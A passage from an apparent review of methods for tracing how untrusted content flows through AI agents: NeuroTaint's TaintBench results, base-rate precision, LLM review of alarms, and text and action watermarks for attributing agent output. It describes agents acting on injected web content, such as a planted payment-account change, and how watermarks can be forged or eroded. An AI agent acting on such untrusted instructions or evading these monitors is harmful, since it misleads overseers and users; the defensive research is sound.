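To test NeuroTaint, Cai and colleagues built TaintBench, a set of 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. Untrusted content reaches or influences a sink in half of the scenarios but not in the rest, although a source and a sink may both appear in those too. They compared NeuroTaint with a baseline modelled on FIDES, the label-tracking system by Costa and colleagues, which treats a path from a source to a sink as strong evidence of influence.

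| | NeuroTaint | FIDES-style baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Real flows detected | 187 | 108 |
| Real flows missed | 13 | 92 |
| False alarms | 16 | 106 |
| Clean scenarios passed | 184 | 94 |
| Precision (share of alarms that are correct) | 0.921 | 0.505 |
| Recall (share of real flows detected) | 0.935 | 0.540 |
| F1 (harmonic mean of precision and recall) | 0.928 | 0.522 |

The baseline is weak. A program that raised an alarm in all 400 scenarios would have a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.667. The baseline raised no alarms on four of the frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its 92 misses. FIDES is also designed to block risky actions while an agent runs, not to identify which text caused them. NeuroTaint's scores are therefore more informative than its lead over the baseline.

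NeuroTaint found 37 of the 40 cases of indirect influence, even though those sources left no recognisable text. It did worse on content that had been paraphrased several times, missing seven of 42 cases.

The false alarms are heavily concentrated in one group of clean scenarios:

| Type of clean scenario | Scenarios | NeuroTaint false alarms | Baseline false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| A source and a sink appear, but nothing flows between them | 140 | 1 | 94 |
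| Other clean scenarios | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| The output resembles the source but did not come from it | 14 | 14 | 9 |
| The model could write the output from its own knowledge | 6 | 1 | 3 |

NeuroTaint got all 14 overlap scenarios wrong. It raised only one false alarm in the six scenarios that tested prior knowledge, but six are too few to show that it handles prior knowledge well.

In the Acme example, if the research agent reads both Acme's notice and the stranger's page, its sentence will resemble both. Given the overlap result, NeuroTaint would probably attribute the sentence to the page even if the agent had relied only on the notice. Matching by meaning detects similarity, and two texts about the same account are similar whether or not one came from the other.

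### What if untrusted content is rare?

Half of TaintBench's scenarios contain a real flow, which makes an alarm more likely to be correct than it would be in ordinary use. Suppose that only 1% of an agent's messages carry untrusted content, and that NeuroTaint keeps the same recall (93.5%) and false alarm rate (16/200, or 8%). In 10,000 messages:

- 100 carry untrusted content, and NeuroTaint flags about 93.5 of them.
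- 9,900 are clean, and NeuroTaint flags 792 of them.

The precision is 93.5 / (93.5 + 792), or about 10.6%, so roughly nine in ten alarms would be false.

This figure depends on how often clean messages resemble something untrusted that the agent read. In TaintBench, 7% of the clean scenarios do. NeuroTaint raised two false alarms in the other 186 clean scenarios, and counting only those, the precision would be about 47%. If an agent compares several pages about the same supplier, probably far more than 7% of its clean messages would resemble untrusted text it had read.

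A second check can remove many false alarms. When Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed the 203 scenarios that NeuroTaint had flagged, it dismissed all 16 false alarms and kept 179 of the 187 real flows. But its instructions were to assume that the flow was real and decide only whether the action was unsafe, so it could dismiss a false alarm because the action looked harmless, without working out where the content came from.

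### Watermarks that identify the writer

If no log survives, the text itself may contain a *watermark*, a statistical pattern that a model adds as it writes. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, March 2026) describes Implicit Execution Tracing (IET), a method that uses watermarks to work out which agent wrote each part of a shared text.

Each agent has its own secret key. Whenever its model chooses a token, IET uses the key to make some tokens slightly more likely and others slightly less, in a pattern that changes with the preceding tokens. An auditor who holds all the keys later calculates how well each token fits each agent's pattern. If xⱼ(a) is that score for token j and agent a, the average over a window of w tokens starting at position t is

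f(t, a) = (xₜ(a) + … + xₜ₊w₋₁(a)) / w.

The right key should produce a high average score, while the wrong keys produce averages of about zero. The auditor attributes each part to the agent with the highest score and looks for the points where the highest-scoring agent changes.

With four to six agents and a window of 64 tokens, IET attributed 82–87% of tokens correctly, compared with 19–32% for GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V3.1 guessing from the text. IET's accuracy fell by 2.4% after translation into French and back, by 5.3% after translation into Chinese and back, and by 5.6% when a tenth of the segments were replaced with unmarked text. In these tests the auditor was given the start of each segment, so real losses could be larger. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that heavier rewriting gradually erodes IET's signal, and they did not test attempts to remove or forge it.

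The method requires every agent to mark its text. The auditor holds the keys that create the marks, so a dishonest auditor could frame an agent. "Acme's payment account is now 4471" is also probably shorter than the smallest window tested, 16 tokens.

*Chronology of Multi-Agent Interactions for Provenance of Evolving Information* (Chang and Echizen, 2025) describes a related system that aims to recover the order in which several agents worked on a text. It too relies on information that agents add to the text while generating it, because later changes often leave little trace of earlier contributions.

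### Watermarks in an agent's actions

*Semantic Behavioral Watermarking* (Ji, Wan and colleagues, October 2026) puts the watermark in an agent's choice of actions instead of its words. The method groups actions with similar meanings, such as two tools that both look up the weather. A secret key and the agent's recent actions determine which groups are "green" at each step, and the agent usually picks a green action from those it was already considering. To check for the watermark, the owner counts the green steps and compares the total with the totals for random keys.

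Renaming a tool usually leaves it in the same group, so the mark can survive. In a test with five models, each check combined the actions from 20 tasks and aimed for a 1% false alarm rate. After another model reworded the tools' names and descriptions, the method detected 49–66% of marked records, compared with 5–17% for a watermark tied to exact names. In a simulated household, where actions were simple commands, the figures were 92–97% and 0–1%. The paraphrasing in these tests changed the wording of the actions, not of messages that the agent sent.

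One drawback of the mark is that marked agents made the same choice as unmarked ones only 72–83% of the time. The mark can also be forged. A secret grouping cut one attack's success rate from 100% to 1.2%, but attackers who copied an agent's recorded actions and chained them into new sequences still succeeded 76–98% of the time. Ji and colleagues say that watermarks are not a substitute for authentication.

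Both methods identify who wrote or acted, not where the ideas came from. An IET auditor calculates the scores from the text and the keys. The research agent's sentence is the same in both Acme histories, so the scores are the same too. The agent's actions may also match, since it could search the web and then send one message in each history. If the payments agent later rewrites the sentence, the new words will carry the payments agent's mark.

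Knowing who wrote each part of a text may not be enough to identify who caused a problem. Nian and colleagues gave a model records of failed tasks and asked which agent was responsible. When the agents' names were removed, IET raised the model's accuracy from at most 4% to 22–24%. But even with all the names in place, the model was right only 33–54% of the time.

### When earlier steps discard the source

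Chen and colleagues argue that if an agent discards a claim's source when it writes a note, checking the note's wording cannot recover that source. Their main example is AuthMem-Bench, a test from *When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026). It uses pairs of histories that contain the same claim and lead to the same later task, but in only one history does the claim's source permit the agent to act on it.

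An agent's memory might contain the sentence "Supplier reports go to Dana." The agent is allowed to send Dana the reports if the user gave this instruction, but not if the agent found the sentence on a web page. If the memory software stores the same sentence in both cases, no examiner, however capable, can tell from the sentence alone where it came from.

This argument is sound, but it applies fully only when the two histories produce identical text. Real notes often differ in wording, and the differences can be evidence about the source, as in the earlier Bayes' rule example. The argument also doesn't rule out recovering the source from a separate log. NeuroTaint can trace a claim through memory because it saves the source labels when the agent writes the note, and it could not reconstruct those labels from the note alone.

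### What each method needs

Rerunning the agent can come close to proof. If only one source changes and the model, its settings and its random choices stay the same, a different message shows that the original depended on that source. An unchanged message proves much less, because another source or the model's own knowledge may have provided the same content. An outside firm would also need assurance that the company had supplied the complete context. The other methods give statistical evidence, whose strength depends on their error rates and on whether someone is trying to fool them.

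| Method | What the investigator needs | What the result can show |
|---|---|---|
| Rerunning the agent with a source changed | The model, its settings and everything the agent read | Near-proof that the message depended on the source, if the message changes |
| Examining the model's internal layers | The model's weights and the context | Evidence that an answer came from memory or from the context |
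| NeuroTaint | A full log, with source labels saved along the way | Evidence that a source resembles the message or influenced the action |
| Implicit Execution Tracing | A fairly long text, marks from every agent and all their keys | Evidence of which agent wrote each part |
| Semantic Behavioral Watermarking | A record of many actions and the owner's key | Evidence of which agent acted |
| Reading the message alone | The message | Evidence only if different sources tend to produce different wording |
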